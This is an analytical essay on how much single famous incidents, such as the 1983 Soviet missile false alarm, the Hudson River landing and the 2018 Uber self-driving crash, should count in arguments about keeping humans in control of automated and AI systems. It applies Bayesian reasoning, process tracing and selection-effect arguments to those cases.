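# How much famous single incidents should count in arguments for keeping humans in control

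## The famous cases and the argument built on them

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person can approve, stop or override what the system does. Arguments about how much oversight to keep in weapons, aircraft, cars and artificial intelligence often rest on a few well-known incidents. Some are rescue cases, in which a person supposedly prevented a disaster. Others are failure cases, in which an automated system, or the person supervising it, caused harm or failed to prevent it. How much one such incident should change a reasonable person's beliefs is a question about evidence, whatever one thinks of human control.

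On 1 October 2026 Vladimir Putin spoke in Moscow to the Valdai Discussion Club, a yearly meeting of Russia specialists. Much of the speech concerned nuclear danger, and The Moscow Times' *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment* (2026) quotes his warning about "a fatal point of no return". On AI, he told the story of a Soviet missile alarm in September 1983. He said any algorithm would have classified the signal as clear grounds for a retaliatory launch, but an experienced officer doubted it, suspected a fault and turned out to be right. With AI in the officer's place, he added, everything could have gone quite differently. RIA Novosti's *Путин напомнил о подвиге ракетчика Петрова, спасшего мир от ядерной войны* (2026) quotes him calling this "a very convincing example". Mamrov (2026), in *Путин, говоря об ИИ в армии, напомнил подвиг советского ракетчика Петрова*, reported the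 remark in stronger terms, as a statement that no AI could have found the error, and added that the Russian army already actively uses weapons with AI.

People have used the story this way for years. *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, presents the officer's decision as a reminder that complex systems will probably always malfunction. It appeared when the US military was first bringing machine learning into its data analysis.

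Brookings, another Washington think tank, uses such cases more carefully. Its essay *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* defends the late 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI should never have the power to start a nuclear war. It discusses the 1983 alarm alongside two other Cold War episodes. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy chose a naval quarantine and quiet diplomacy over air strikes. During NATO's Able Archer exercise of November 1983, the Soviet side readied real warheads, and an American general, Leonard Perroots, advised against responding in kind. On this account, a person in each episode showed better judgment than the doctrine of the day, and a machine trained on that doctrine might have chosen war. The essay also warns that people will not always show restraint, and allows that a very good AI might have judged these situations better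 than some humans would.

The day after Putin's speech, the journalist Joshua Keating took the opposite side in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, published in the online publication Transformer. Keating (2026) observed that when people speak of keeping a human in the loop, they presumably picture someone like the officer of 1983. He contrasted that picture with an incident CNN had reported two weeks earlier. During the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst, working with AI, had wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes were in the air before anyone found the mistake, and one of CNN's sources believed that it "almost started a war".

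### Three standard cases

Three incidents come up more than any others.

In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five intercontinental missiles approaching from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the sensors.

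On 15 January 2009, a flock of geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, shortly after it took off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. Captain Chesley Sullenberger decided he could not reach a runway and landed the aircraft on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed, but did not brake in time.

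The first two cases are rescues and the third is a failure. They also differ in what the person's job was, which matters if someone concludes from them that a human should stay "in control".

### Forms of human oversight

Researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law propose a working definition of oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). They define it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. The researchers measure its effectiveness by how much less likely and less severe it makes harm, so a person who has a stop button but never the time or knowledge to use it does not provide effective oversight.

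Writers on the subject usually distinguish three forms of human control by where the person stands relative to a "loop" of decisions. A person *in the loop* approves each decision before it takes effect. A person *on the loop* watches the system run and can step in. A person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews results in bulk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a drawback of each. Approving every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and under a heavy workload people begin to approve decisions without checking them. Monitoring keeps the system fast but depends on the person's attention, which fades. Reviewing results in bulk suits large systems but detects harm to individuals late.

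The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" obscure a causal difference that Baum and Laux (2026) describe in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A process with a person in the loop produces no decision without that person's contribution, while a process with a person on the loop runs by default, and the person can stop it or change its course. They point to two neighbouring steps on a well-known scale of automation. At one step, the computer acts if the human approves. At the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto the action before it proceeds. The two arrangements may look alike to the operator, but an operator who fails to respond holds up the decision in the first and lets it through in the second. The operator in Tempe was on the loop. Whether Petrov was closer to being in the loop or on it depends on how the Soviet chain of command would have treated his silence.

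Baum and Laux also count periodic review, and limits that people set in advance, as kinds of correction. Both affect only future decisions, so the people who do this work rarely become famous. If an engineer prevents a crash in June by tightening a threshold in March, few people will hear about it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* makes a similar point about the 1983 case. The people who design and train a warning system may add more value than the officer who overrules it, but their work rarely makes the news.

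Practice seems to be drifting from having a human approve each action towards having a human monitor the system and step in when needed. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports interviews in which nearly everyone described the first arrangement, the human in the loop, as the current default. Many expected a move to the second, the human on the loop, as confidence grew. One interviewee from the energy industry spoke of being able to "incrementally release the human". The European Union's AI Act leaves room for either form. Its rule on human oversight of high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires that overseers be able to disregard or reverse an output and halt the system safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, with some exceptions for police and border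 work, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways oversight can succeed, each more demanding than the one before. In a handover, people take charge when the machine fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, they notice that the machine is wrong and decide whether to overrule it. In synergy, they correct its errors and otherwise trust it, well enough that person and machine together outperform either alone. The Hudson landing resembles a handover, and Sullenberger had no computer error to correct. The 1983 alarm is a case of error detection. None of the three famous incidents is evidence of synergy, because showing synergy would take a record of many decisions, including those in which the person was right to leave the machine alone.

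### The argument from rescue cases

People who cite a rescue case seldom spell out the whole argument. Written in full, it runs as follows.

1. A person intervened.
2. Without the intervention, disaster would have followed.
3. A machine in that person's place would have failed.
4. Such situations recur, and people in them usually act as well as this person did.
5. Therefore a human should stay in control.

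Premise 1 is an existence claim (that something can happen), so one sound case is enough to prove it. If Petrov disbelieved a false alarm, then a person can catch a machine's error. But the accounts disagree about what he did. Brookings describes him as declining to recommend retaliation, MIT Sloan Management Review as declining to approve it, and Keating as declining to alert his superiors. These are different acts, and they imply that he had very different amounts of power.

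Premise 2 is also an existence claim, but a stronger one, because it includes a claim about what would have happened if the person had acted otherwise. Records can't document a war that didn't happen, so to support this premise one has to examine everything that stood between the person's decision and the disaster, including other people who might have stopped it.

Premise 3 is a comparative claim (that one arrangement does better than a stated alternative) about a single occasion. Its strength depends on which machine the speaker has in mind. Putin's "any algorithm" covers all of them, so a single counterexample refutes it. For example, a rule to treat any report of fewer than fifty missiles as a probable fault would have ignored the 1983 alarm, whether or not it would be a wise rule. The Brookings essay considers a narrower case, an AI trained on the prevailing doctrine, but is inconsistent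 about how it would have behaved. The essay first calls the answer "anyone's guess", then concludes some paragraphs later that an automated control centre, or a different officer, would likely have drawn the wrong conclusion.

That mention of a different officer is a problem for premise 4, which contains claims about both how often such situations arise and how often people act well in them. CNAS likewise stresses that another officer, one who simply trusted the system, could have brought about a nuclear war. Both remarks weaken the argument, even though they make Petrov more admirable. If most officers in his chair would have believed the screen, the world was saved by the character of the man who happened to be on shift, and a policy of keeping a human at the post would more often put an ordinary officer there. The Cuban example has the same problem. Brookings itself reports that almost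 all of Kennedy's advisers, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended air strikes. If the strikes would have been a catastrophe, Kennedy judged well but almost all of his advisers did not.

According to RIA Novosti, Putin credited people with instinct, intuition and a capacity for unobvious decisions that *sometimes* prove to be the only right ones. This is a modest claim that such decisions happen, and it would be true whether officers caught nine false alarms in ten or one in fifty.

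The conclusion, line 5, is a comparative claim about a policy across all the occasions on which it would apply. Premises 1 to 3 concern one occasion, so the argument needs premise 4 to get from that case to the policy. The story provides less evidence for premise 4 than for any other premise. MIT Sloan Management Review tells the story and credits Petrov with perhaps saving mankind, but then cautions readers against extrapolating too far from a "sample size of one".

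### The mirror argument

Failure cases support an argument with the same structure and the opposite conclusion. First, a person was supervising a machine or using its output. Second, the person failed to act or acted wrongly, and harm followed that a better decision would have prevented. Third, a machine without that person would have done no worse. Fourth, such lapses are common. Therefore, a human in control is poor protection. The first two premises are existence claims, the third is a comparison, and the fourth is a claim about frequency.

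Keating argues that a human in the loop does not remove the dangers of AI in war. This is a weaker claim than the full argument that machines would do better alone, and his cases fit it. Besides the Chinese ship, he cites reporting by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that soldiers in the Gaza war often rubber-stamped targets proposed by an AI system, Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. He also cites the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 150 people, mostly children. The likely cause was outdated data in the targeting system.

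The ship incident is harder to classify than it looks because, as Keating notes, nobody outside has learned how the analyst used the AI or how the mistake came to light. If an officer further up the chain grew suspicious and checked the cargo, the incident shows human oversight failing with the analyst and working with the officer.

Lavender raises a different difficulty. Its 10% error figure is a rate, which most famous cases lack, but it doesn't show how many of the machine's errors the soldiers caught. If they caught none, their approval was useless as a check, and removing it would not have changed the bombing. That would be a reason to doubt this form of oversight, but not to think the machine would have done better without it. A useless check can still do damage. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control and gives people responsibility without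 the power to prevent harm. Commanders who believe in such a check may use a system they would otherwise have kept off the battlefield.

The frequency step of the mirror argument has more than anecdotes to support it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on how supervising automation affects the supervisor. They start from the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system can do alone, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is when the system fails. Users of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, get so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. This evidence of a mechanism gives a reason to expect lapses in settings where nobody has counted them, but it doesn't show how often they happen.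 Mitchell and colleagues themselves conclude that designers should support overseers better, with deliberate points of friction in the software, staff rotation and training that preserves their skills.

Keating reports a long-standing observation that as systems become more automated, total errors fall while the share attributable to humans rises. The human share can rise even when people perform no worse. For example, an operation might have 100 errors a year, 50 by people and 50 by machines. If better machines eliminate 40 of the machine errors, 60 errors remain, and the human share rises from 50% to 83% although people make as many mistakes as before.

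### The hypothesis and the arithmetic of belief

Rescue cases and failure cases both bear on a single hypothesis: *a human veto lowers expected harm compared with the best available design without one.*

"Veto" here means the power to stop or override the system, including by taking over the controls, so it covers both gates and switches. Expected harm is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. It includes the harm that vetoes cause, as when an overseer cancels a correct decision or takes too long over an urgent one. "Best available design" means that the veto must not be compared with a bad machine. For 1983, Petrov should be compared with the safest automatic arrangement that engineers of the time could have built, perhaps one that held fire until a second kind of sensor confirmed the warning, rather than with a warning satellite wired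 straight to the missiles. The hypothesis can also be true in one field and false in another. Baum and Laux mention emergency braking in a car, which happens too fast for any person to correct, and a veto there could hardly lower harm.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule of probability for changing a belief in the light of evidence, states how much an incident should count. It takes its simplest form in odds. Prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Then

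posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Someone who thinks the hypothesis is as likely to be true as false has prior odds of 1 to 1. Suppose this person learns of an incident that is three times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3. The posterior odds are then 3 to 1, which is a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. A sceptic who began at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would move to 3 to 9, or 25%. They still disagree, although both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. An incident with a ratio of 1 would change neither estimate, however dramatic it was.

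Suppose that overseers catch 60% of a machine's serious errors if the hypothesis is true and only 20% if it is false. If one such error occurs and the overseer catches it, the ratio is 60/20, or 3. If the overseer misses it, the ratio is 40/80, or one half, and the person at even odds drops to 33%. Under these assumptions, a catch and a miss together would still raise that person's probability from 50% to 60%, because 3 × ½ gives odds of 1.5 to 1. The calculation assumes that the two errors were picked at random from all that occurred, regardless of how they ended.

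## What one case can and cannot establish

How much a single case proves depends on the claim. If the records are accurate, one case of a person catching a warning system's serious error proves that people can catch such errors, but it is weak evidence about how often they do.

The catch rate is the share of serious machine errors that overseers catch. Someone with no idea what it is might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The expected rate is then 0.50. If a person's beliefs are equivalent to *a* catches and *b* misses, the expected rate is a/(a + b), and one more catch raises it to (a + 1)/(a + b + 1). A uniform prior is equivalent to one catch and one miss, so a real catch raises the expected rate from 1/2 to 2/3, or 0.67. If someone's beliefs are already equivalent to ten catches and ten misses, a real catch raises it from 10/20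 to 11/21, or 0.52.

| Belief about the catch rate before the case | Expected rate before | Expected rate after one catch |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance that it is zero; otherwise any value equally likely | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Any value equally likely | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Worth twenty earlier errors, evenly split | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Worth two hundred earlier errors, evenly split | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The person in the top row, who seriously doubted that people could do it at all, learns the most. Even so, one catch leaves the rate very uncertain. Someone who started from a uniform prior should afterwards assign 90% probability to the range from 22% to 97%, which includes overseers who miss three errors in four and overseers who miss almost none.

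A case in which a human caught an error is evidence about how often human overseers catch errors, but not about how often the best automatic check does. Someone who knows nothing about either rate would give a 50% chance that the humans' rate is higher, and one human catch would raise this to 67%. If they had instead started at 50% with beliefs about humans based on twenty earlier errors, it would rise only to 52%. The case also provides no evidence about how often overseers cancel correct decisions, which affects whether a veto lowers expected harm.

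### Testing the story itself

These calculations assume that the overseer really caught the error. Checking this requires studying the evidence within the case, which political scientists call process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) describes four tests, adapted from Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. Failing a *hoop test* eliminates a hypothesis, but passing does little to confirm it. Passing a *smoking-gun test* strongly confirms a hypothesis, and failing weakens it only somewhat. A *straw in the wind* test shifts belief slightly in either direction. A *doubly decisive* test confirms one hypothesis and eliminates its rivals.

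Bennett (2014) expresses the tests as likelihood ratios in *Process Tracing with Bayes*. In his smoking-gun example, an explanation starts with a probability of 40%. The evidence has a 20% chance of turning up if the explanation is true and a 5% chance if it is false, a ratio of 4. Finding the evidence raises the explanation's probability to 73%, while not finding it lowers the probability only to 36%. If the chances were 95% and 60%, as they might be in a hoop test, finding the evidence would raise the probability from 40% to 51%, and not finding it would lower the probability to 8%.

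These tests can be applied to the claim that Petrov himself recognised the 1983 alarm as false. One hoop test is whether he held off reporting a genuine attack in the first minutes. If the records showed that he reported one, the claim would be very doubtful. But an officer who froze, or who had orders to wait, would pass this test too. A smoking gun would be a log entry or recording, made before any missile could have landed, in which he called the alarm false and gave the small number of missiles as his reason. The absence of such a record would prove little, since an officer in an emergency does not write everything down. An interview years later in which he gave the same reason would be weaker evidence, closer to a straw in the wind, because people often remember their decisions as clearer than they were.

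Several weak pieces of evidence like these can add up, but only if they are independent. Bennett points out that a piece of evidence wholly determined by another adds nothing, so ten accounts of the alarm that all go back to one interview count as one. Even perfect records would not raise the expected catch rate above the figures in the table, which already assume that the catch was real.

Bennett also recommends working backwards from a person's conclusion. Someone who moves from 40% to 95% after seeing some evidence must think that evidence about 28 times as probable if the theory is true as if it is false. Someone who starts at even odds and becomes 95% sure, after hearing about Petrov, that a human veto lowers expected harm must think the evidence 19 times as probable if that hypothesis is true. If overseers catch 60% of serious errors when it is true, they would have to catch only about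 3% when it is false. Few people who tell the story would defend that figure. Such numbers can suggest more precision than anyone has, and in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation* Bennett describes such explicit calculation as promising but unproven. It is used here only to show what the person had already assumed.

### Hard cases and easy cases

The political scientist Harry Eckstein argued that some cases deserve more weight than others. A *least likely* case is one where a theory has poor prospects, so a success there is impressive. Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, calls this the "Sinatra inference", after the song about New York, because whoever succeeds in the hardest place should succeed in easier ones. In a *most likely* case, where the theory has good prospects, a failure is damaging. An expected success or failure does little to strengthen or weaken a theory.

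Flyvbjerg's *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006) gives an example from occupational medicine. To find out whether organic solvents cause brain damage in workers, a clinic chose a single workplace that followed all the safety rules. If the damage occurred there, it would probably occur in less careful firms too.

The 1983 alarm looks like a case where human oversight was least likely to work, because Petrov had little time and the system in front of him reported an attack. If a person can catch an error under those conditions, people in hospitals and banks should be able to as well. But the error was fairly easy to doubt, because five missiles would have made an oddly small attack. A false report of several hundred would have been a harder test. Petrov was also a lieutenant colonel, not a junior officer, which makes his success less surprising.

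Researchers can easily misjudge how hard a test a case provides, even after long study. Flyvbjerg chose the Danish city of Aalborg for his research because its tradition of rational planning was unusually strong. He reasoned that if planning gave way to power there, it would give way anywhere in Denmark. Halfway through, he realised that the local Chamber of Industry and Commerce was also unusually powerful, so the inference did not hold.

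The Tempe crash is ambiguous in the opposite way. Supervising the car was the operator's job, so the crash looks like a most likely case for oversight, and the failure looks damning. But the research that Mitchell and colleagues review suggests that people supervise worst when a machine usually manages without them. If so, Tempe was a hard case, and the operator's failure reveals little about an officer who has to judge one rare alarm. Levy allows strong conclusions from a single case only if the theory makes fairly precise predictions and the researcher decides in advance what would count for or against it. Arguments that cite Petrov or Tempe usually meet neither condition.

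### When one report is enough in medicine

Doctors face the same problem when a patient falls ill after taking a drug. Most such reports are weak evidence, because the patient might have fallen ill anyway. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four kinds of reaction for which one good report can establish the cause:

- The drug, or a substance the body makes from it, forms the injury. For example, some patients have had urinary stones made of the drug triamterene.
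- The place or pattern of the injury points to the drug, as when a chemotherapy drug leaks out of a vein and damages the tissue around it.
- A test can reproduce the reaction. To test for an allergy that needs both a drug and light, doctors apply patches with and without the drug and expose only some of them to ultraviolet light.
- The patient has an infection, and the microbe is the same one that was in the treatment.

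A stone that contains only a little triamterene doesn't prove that the drug caused it, because the drug may have settled in a stone that was already forming. Aronson and Hauben say that even reactions that need no further proof require separate studies to measure the risk. One report can therefore prove that a drug causes stones without showing whether it does so in one patient in a hundred or one in a million.

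Regulators have relied heavily on case reports when withdrawing drugs. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* examined withdrawals from 1953 to 2013 and found that case reports were part of the evidence for 71% of them. The share fell from 85% in the 1950s to 35% after 2000, though the recent figure is based on few products.

Benefits are harder to prove than harms of this kind, since patients often recover on their own. In *When are randomised trials unnecessary*, Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) ask when an effect is so large that it can be seen without a trial. One of their examples is a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The mother closed the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came loose.

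The calculation compares the rate of change with and without the treatment. The technique took less than ten seconds. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put through 720 periods of ten seconds. Glasziou and colleagues count half a success in those periods instead of none, to avoid dividing by zero. The rate ratio is then 1 ÷ (0.5/720), or 1,440. They suggest that a ratio above 10 very probably reflects a real effect, provided that chance alone would produce the result less than 1% of the time. Weaker effects are harder to trust without randomised trials. Other kinds of evidence misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, where the relative risks were only around 2.

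Glasziou and colleagues warn, however, that the figure of 1,440 probably exaggerates the effect, since people report successes more readily than failures. It is also not a success rate, which was 79% (15 of 19 children) in the one case series they found. They also separate whether a treatment works from whether it works better than the alternatives. An operation for heartburn cut the share of patients with abnormal test results from 95% to 5%, so it clearly worked, but they would still want a randomised trial to find out whether it was better than drugs or other operations.

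### The three standard cases by medical standards

The two medical papers suggest that one case can establish a cause when the mechanism is known, the change from what came before is sharp, and no rival cause is plausible. The standard cases meet these conditions to different degrees.

The Hudson landing is the strongest case. An airliner that loses both engines just after take-off will come down within minutes, and if nobody controls it, it will crash. How a pilot's control can prevent that is well understood, and the outcome was very different from what would have happened without Sullenberger's. The rest of the crew, the aircraft's systems and the rescuers also contributed, but their contributions don't cast doubt on the claim that a pilot can save an aircraft in this situation. Whether another pilot or an automatic system would have done as well is a comparative question, like how the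 heartburn operation compares with its alternatives.

The 1983 alarm meets the conditions only for the narrower claim that Petrov recognised an error. He had a sensible reason to doubt the alarm, so the mechanism is clear enough. The claim that he prevented a war lacks a visible change, since there was no war before his decision and none after it. Glasziou and colleagues class strokes among the medical conditions whose course is hardest to predict, because a stroke may or may not come. If a patient takes a pill and then has no stroke, that does not show the pill works. The absence of war after the alarm presents the same problem, and it also has rival explanations, including that someone else in the chain of command might have stopped a launch.

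The Tempe crash shows that a supervised self-driving car can kill, since the harm and its physical cause are beyond doubt. It doesn't settle how to divide the blame, because the software and the operator both failed, and Herzberg might have lived if either had performed better. Critics of automation and critics of human oversight can both cite the crash, each treating a different failure as the important one. Neither group can calculate a failure rate from it without knowing how many miles such cars had driven.

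### When a success counts against the rule

So far, a catch has always raised the expected catch rate, if only slightly, but it need not. The statistician I. J. Good showed why in a one-page note, *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring* (1967). In his example, the hypothesis is that all crows are black, and we know that we live in one of two worlds. One has 100 black crows, no other crows and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and the same million other birds. Someone picks a bird at random from our world, and it is a black crow.

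Here, a black crow is evidence against the hypothesis that all crows are black, even though it fits that hypothesis. The chance of picking a black crow is about 1 in 10,000 in the world where all crows are black and about 1 in 1,000 in the world with a white crow. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 10 to 1 against the hypothesis, and a person who began at even odds should now give it a probability of about 9%.

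The philosopher Carl Hempel replied in *The White Shoe: No Red Herring* (1967) that the black crow alone supports the hypothesis, and counts against it only when combined with Good's extra information about the two worlds. Hempel is right that the result depends on this information. But everyone who judges a real incident has some background knowledge, so for practical purposes Good's point stands.

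The example also applies to rescues. We can imagine two possible worlds, each with a million shifts in control rooms. In one, the machines are sound and raise only 10 false alarms, all of which the overseers catch. In the other, the machines are faulty and raise 200 false alarms, of which the overseers catch 100. We look at one shift at random and find a false alarm that the overseer caught. This is ten times as probable in the world with faulty machines, so the rescue is evidence *against* the claim that overseers always catch false alarms.

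This differs from the earlier calculations, in which a catch always favoured the overseer, because those started from an error that had already occurred. Given a false alarm, a catch is twice as probable in the world with sound machines, which favours the overseers. But a false alarm is twenty times as probable in the world with faulty machines, so the combined evidence favours that world by ten to one.

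A rescue is therefore evidence about the machine as well as the person. In this example, it lowers confidence in the overseers but strengthens the case for having them, since they stop 100 false alarms in the world with faulty machines and only 10 in the other. So Petrov's case can support the claim that warning systems badly need watching even if it doesn't support the claim that people are good at catching errors.

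### Anecdotes and case studies

Many researchers would dismiss all such stories as anecdotes. Flyvbjerg quotes a dictionary of sociology's claim that a case study cannot provide reliable information about the broader class. The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote with Julian Stanley in 1966 that studies of a single group, observed once, had "almost no scientific value". Campbell later changed his mind and became one of the strongest defenders of case studies.

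Flyvbjerg's reply rests partly on logic. A single case can refute any universal claim, as one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, so the dictionary is wrong about claims of this kind. This is enough to refute the crudest positions on human oversight. Petrov's case, if the story is accurate, shows that people sometimes catch a machine's errors, and the Tempe crash shows that a supervisor does not always make a machine safe.

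Flyvbjerg holds that one can often generalise from a single case. His best example comes from physics, where a piece of metal and a feather fall at the same speed in a vacuum tube, and we can accept the result without testing a random sample of feathers. But that works because the same law applies to every feather. Overseers vary with their training, their fatigue and the machine they are overseeing, so one officer's actions are a poor guide to what another would do. Flyvbjerg also grants that large samples are essential for learning how common something is.

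Flyvbjerg also argues that close study corrects the researcher. People who spend years on a case typically report that it overturned their expectations, because a detailed case offers dozens of places where a theory can go wrong. This is a strong defence of accident investigations, which can show how an overseer caught or missed an error and suggest where else that might happen. It gives less support to Petrov's story as speakers usually tell it, in a few sentences with the conclusion attached. The expertise that Flyvbjerg says comes from cases also depends on intimate knowledge of several thousand of them.

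Flyvbjerg says that whether we can generalise from a case depends on how the researcher chose it. Researchers at least chose the Danish city and the solvent workplace before anybody knew the result, whereas the alarm, the landing and the crash became famous because of how they ended.

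## How cases are selected before we hear of them

How someone learned of a case is part of their evidence. Suppose a visitor to a control room happens to see an overseer catch a serious error, and a newspaper reader learns of it the next day. They know the same facts about the catch, but their evidence differs because the visitor would have been there even if nothing had happened, whereas the reader would then have heard nothing.

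A selection effect is a distortion that arises when we are more likely to hear of some kinds of case than others. Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, explains the idea with an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington. If the holes in a net are too wide to hold small fish, anything it catches will be large whatever lives in the pond, so a large catch is no evidence about the typical size. If the net could also hold small fish, a large catch would suggest that most of the fish there are large. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* adds the examples of a mail survey, which covers only the people who reply, and old trading records, which cover only what someone preserved.

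### The arithmetic of a single rescue

In a hypothetical control room, the machine makes serious errors equally often whoever is on duty. Rescues happen on 5% of shifts if oversight works well and on 1% if it works badly. Someone who starts at even odds, picks one shift at random and finds a rescue has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, and should become 83% sure that oversight works well.

Suppose an enthusiast searches the records of many shifts and reports only that they contain a rescue. The chance of finding at least one rescue in *n* shifts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ if oversight works well and 1 − 0.99ⁿ if it works badly. The likelihood ratio is the first chance divided by the second.

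| Shifts searched | Chance of at least one rescue if oversight works well | Chance if it works badly | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it works well, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 5.0 | 83% |
| 10 | 40% | 9.6% | 4.2 | 81% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 1.0 | 50% |

After searching 1,000 shifts, the enthusiast would almost certainly have a rescue to report whether oversight was good or bad, so the report provides almost no evidence. The number of rescues would still be very informative, because good oversight would produce about 50 and bad oversight about 10. If the shifts are independent, a count of 50 favours good oversight by nearly a billion billion to one, while a count of 25 favours neither.

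The shifts without a rescue matter too. If an inspector chooses 100 shifts in advance and finds exactly one rescue, the result favours bad oversight by about 12 to 1, because good oversight should have produced about five. Someone who heard only about the rescue, and mistakenly assumed that shift was chosen at random, would think it favoured good oversight by 5 to 1.

The same arithmetic applies to failure cases. If harmful lapses occur on 1% of shifts under good oversight and 5% under bad oversight, a critic who searches 1,000 shifts will almost certainly find a lapse either way.

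As the table shows, selection can weaken evidence a little or almost completely. *Discrimination-Conduciveness and Observation Selection Effects* defines selection effects by how much a change in the observation process affects how well the evidence distinguishes between two hypotheses.

### "This happened" or "something like this happened"

The enthusiast might object that we know the rescue happened on a particular shift, say shift 437, and not merely on some shift, and that a rescue on shift 437 is five times as probable if oversight works well. The requirement of total evidence, the principle that we should judge a hypothesis by everything we know and not by a vaguer summary, seems to support this objection.

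Philosophers have argued about such cases since Hacking's *The inverse gambler's fallacy* (1987). A gambler sees one roll of two dice come up double six and concludes that there have probably been many rolls that night. This is a mistake, because other rolls don't make a double six on this roll any more likely. Hacking argued that an inference in cosmology rests on the same error. The constants of physics seem to lie in the narrow range that permits life, and some people infer from this that our universe is one of many, most of them lifeless.

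*Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?* (Goff, 2024) describes the exchange that followed. P. J. McGrath imagined a woman, Jane, who sleeps while an unknown number of players each roll two dice once. Someone will wake her if any player rolls a double six. When she wakes, she can reasonably infer that there were several players, because more players make a double six more likely.

Roger White replied with a different version, in which each of an unknown number of sleepers has a partner who rolls two dice. Jane wakes only if her own partner rolls a double six. Waking up then gives her no reason to believe there are other sleepers, since their partners' rolls don't affect whether she wakes. White argued that our position is like Jane's, because if some other universe had permitted life and ours had not, we would not have been around to notice.

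A newspaper reader is like Jane in McGrath's version. Somebody will probably write about a rescue wherever it happens, so the reader has learned only that *some* shift had one. An employee who sees a rescue on her own shift is like Jane in White's version. She can describe it as a rescue on "this shift", so for her the ratio is 5 however many shifts other people worked.

Even if oversight works badly, a rescue is about 100 times as likely to occur in 1,000 shifts as in a single one. News of a rescue can therefore be good evidence that a system has been running for a long time, even when it is poor evidence about the people who supervise it.

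Some philosophers reject the requirement of total evidence. In *The Fine-Tuning Argument and the Requirement of Total Evidence*, Epstein (2016) imagines fishing the same lake with a net that can catch fish of any size. Catching a large fish is then evidence that most of the fish are large. But the angler could name the fish Asha and describe the evidence as "I caught Asha", which was equally likely whatever the size of the other fish. The more specific description seems to destroy good evidence. Epstein proposes that we describe an outcome only in terms that were available before we observed it. *In Defense of the Requirement of Total Evidence* (2022) replies that Epstein's examples do not refute the requirement on a natural reading of it, and Goff agrees.

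Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, accept that we can't ignore specific evidence but conclude that life in our universe does support the existence of others. One of their points is about names. Suppose there are two universes, and we give a name to the first if it contains life and otherwise to the second. The chance that the named universe contains life is then the chance that at least one of the two does.

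Incidents become famous after people see how they turned out. Suppose two shifts each have an independent 5% chance of a rescue, and a shift becomes famous if it has one. The chance that at least one shift has a rescue is 9.75%, compared with 5% for a shift chosen in advance.

The dispute about universes may last because nobody can observe how we came to be in this one. But we can often find out how the story of an incident reached us, and then it doesn't matter whether we name the shift. Suppose the enthusiast searches 1,000 shifts and presents one of the rescues at random. The chance that it is the one on shift 437 is a thousandth of the chance of finding any rescue, or about 0.1% under both hypotheses, so the ratio is still about 1. If an inspector picks one of the 1,000 shifts at random before looking, the chance of picking shift 437 and finding a rescue is a thousandth of 5% under one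 hypothesis and a thousandth of 1% under the other, so the ratio is still 5.

We can also make too much of selection. Kotzen points out that if we treat "the process produced this result" as a background fact, the result becomes certain under every hypothesis, and no observation could be evidence for anything. Someone who dismisses the 1983 alarm entirely because "we would not be discussing it otherwise" comes close to this mistake. The right comparison is how likely the whole process was, under each hypothesis, to bring us this story.

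### How the 1983 alarm became public

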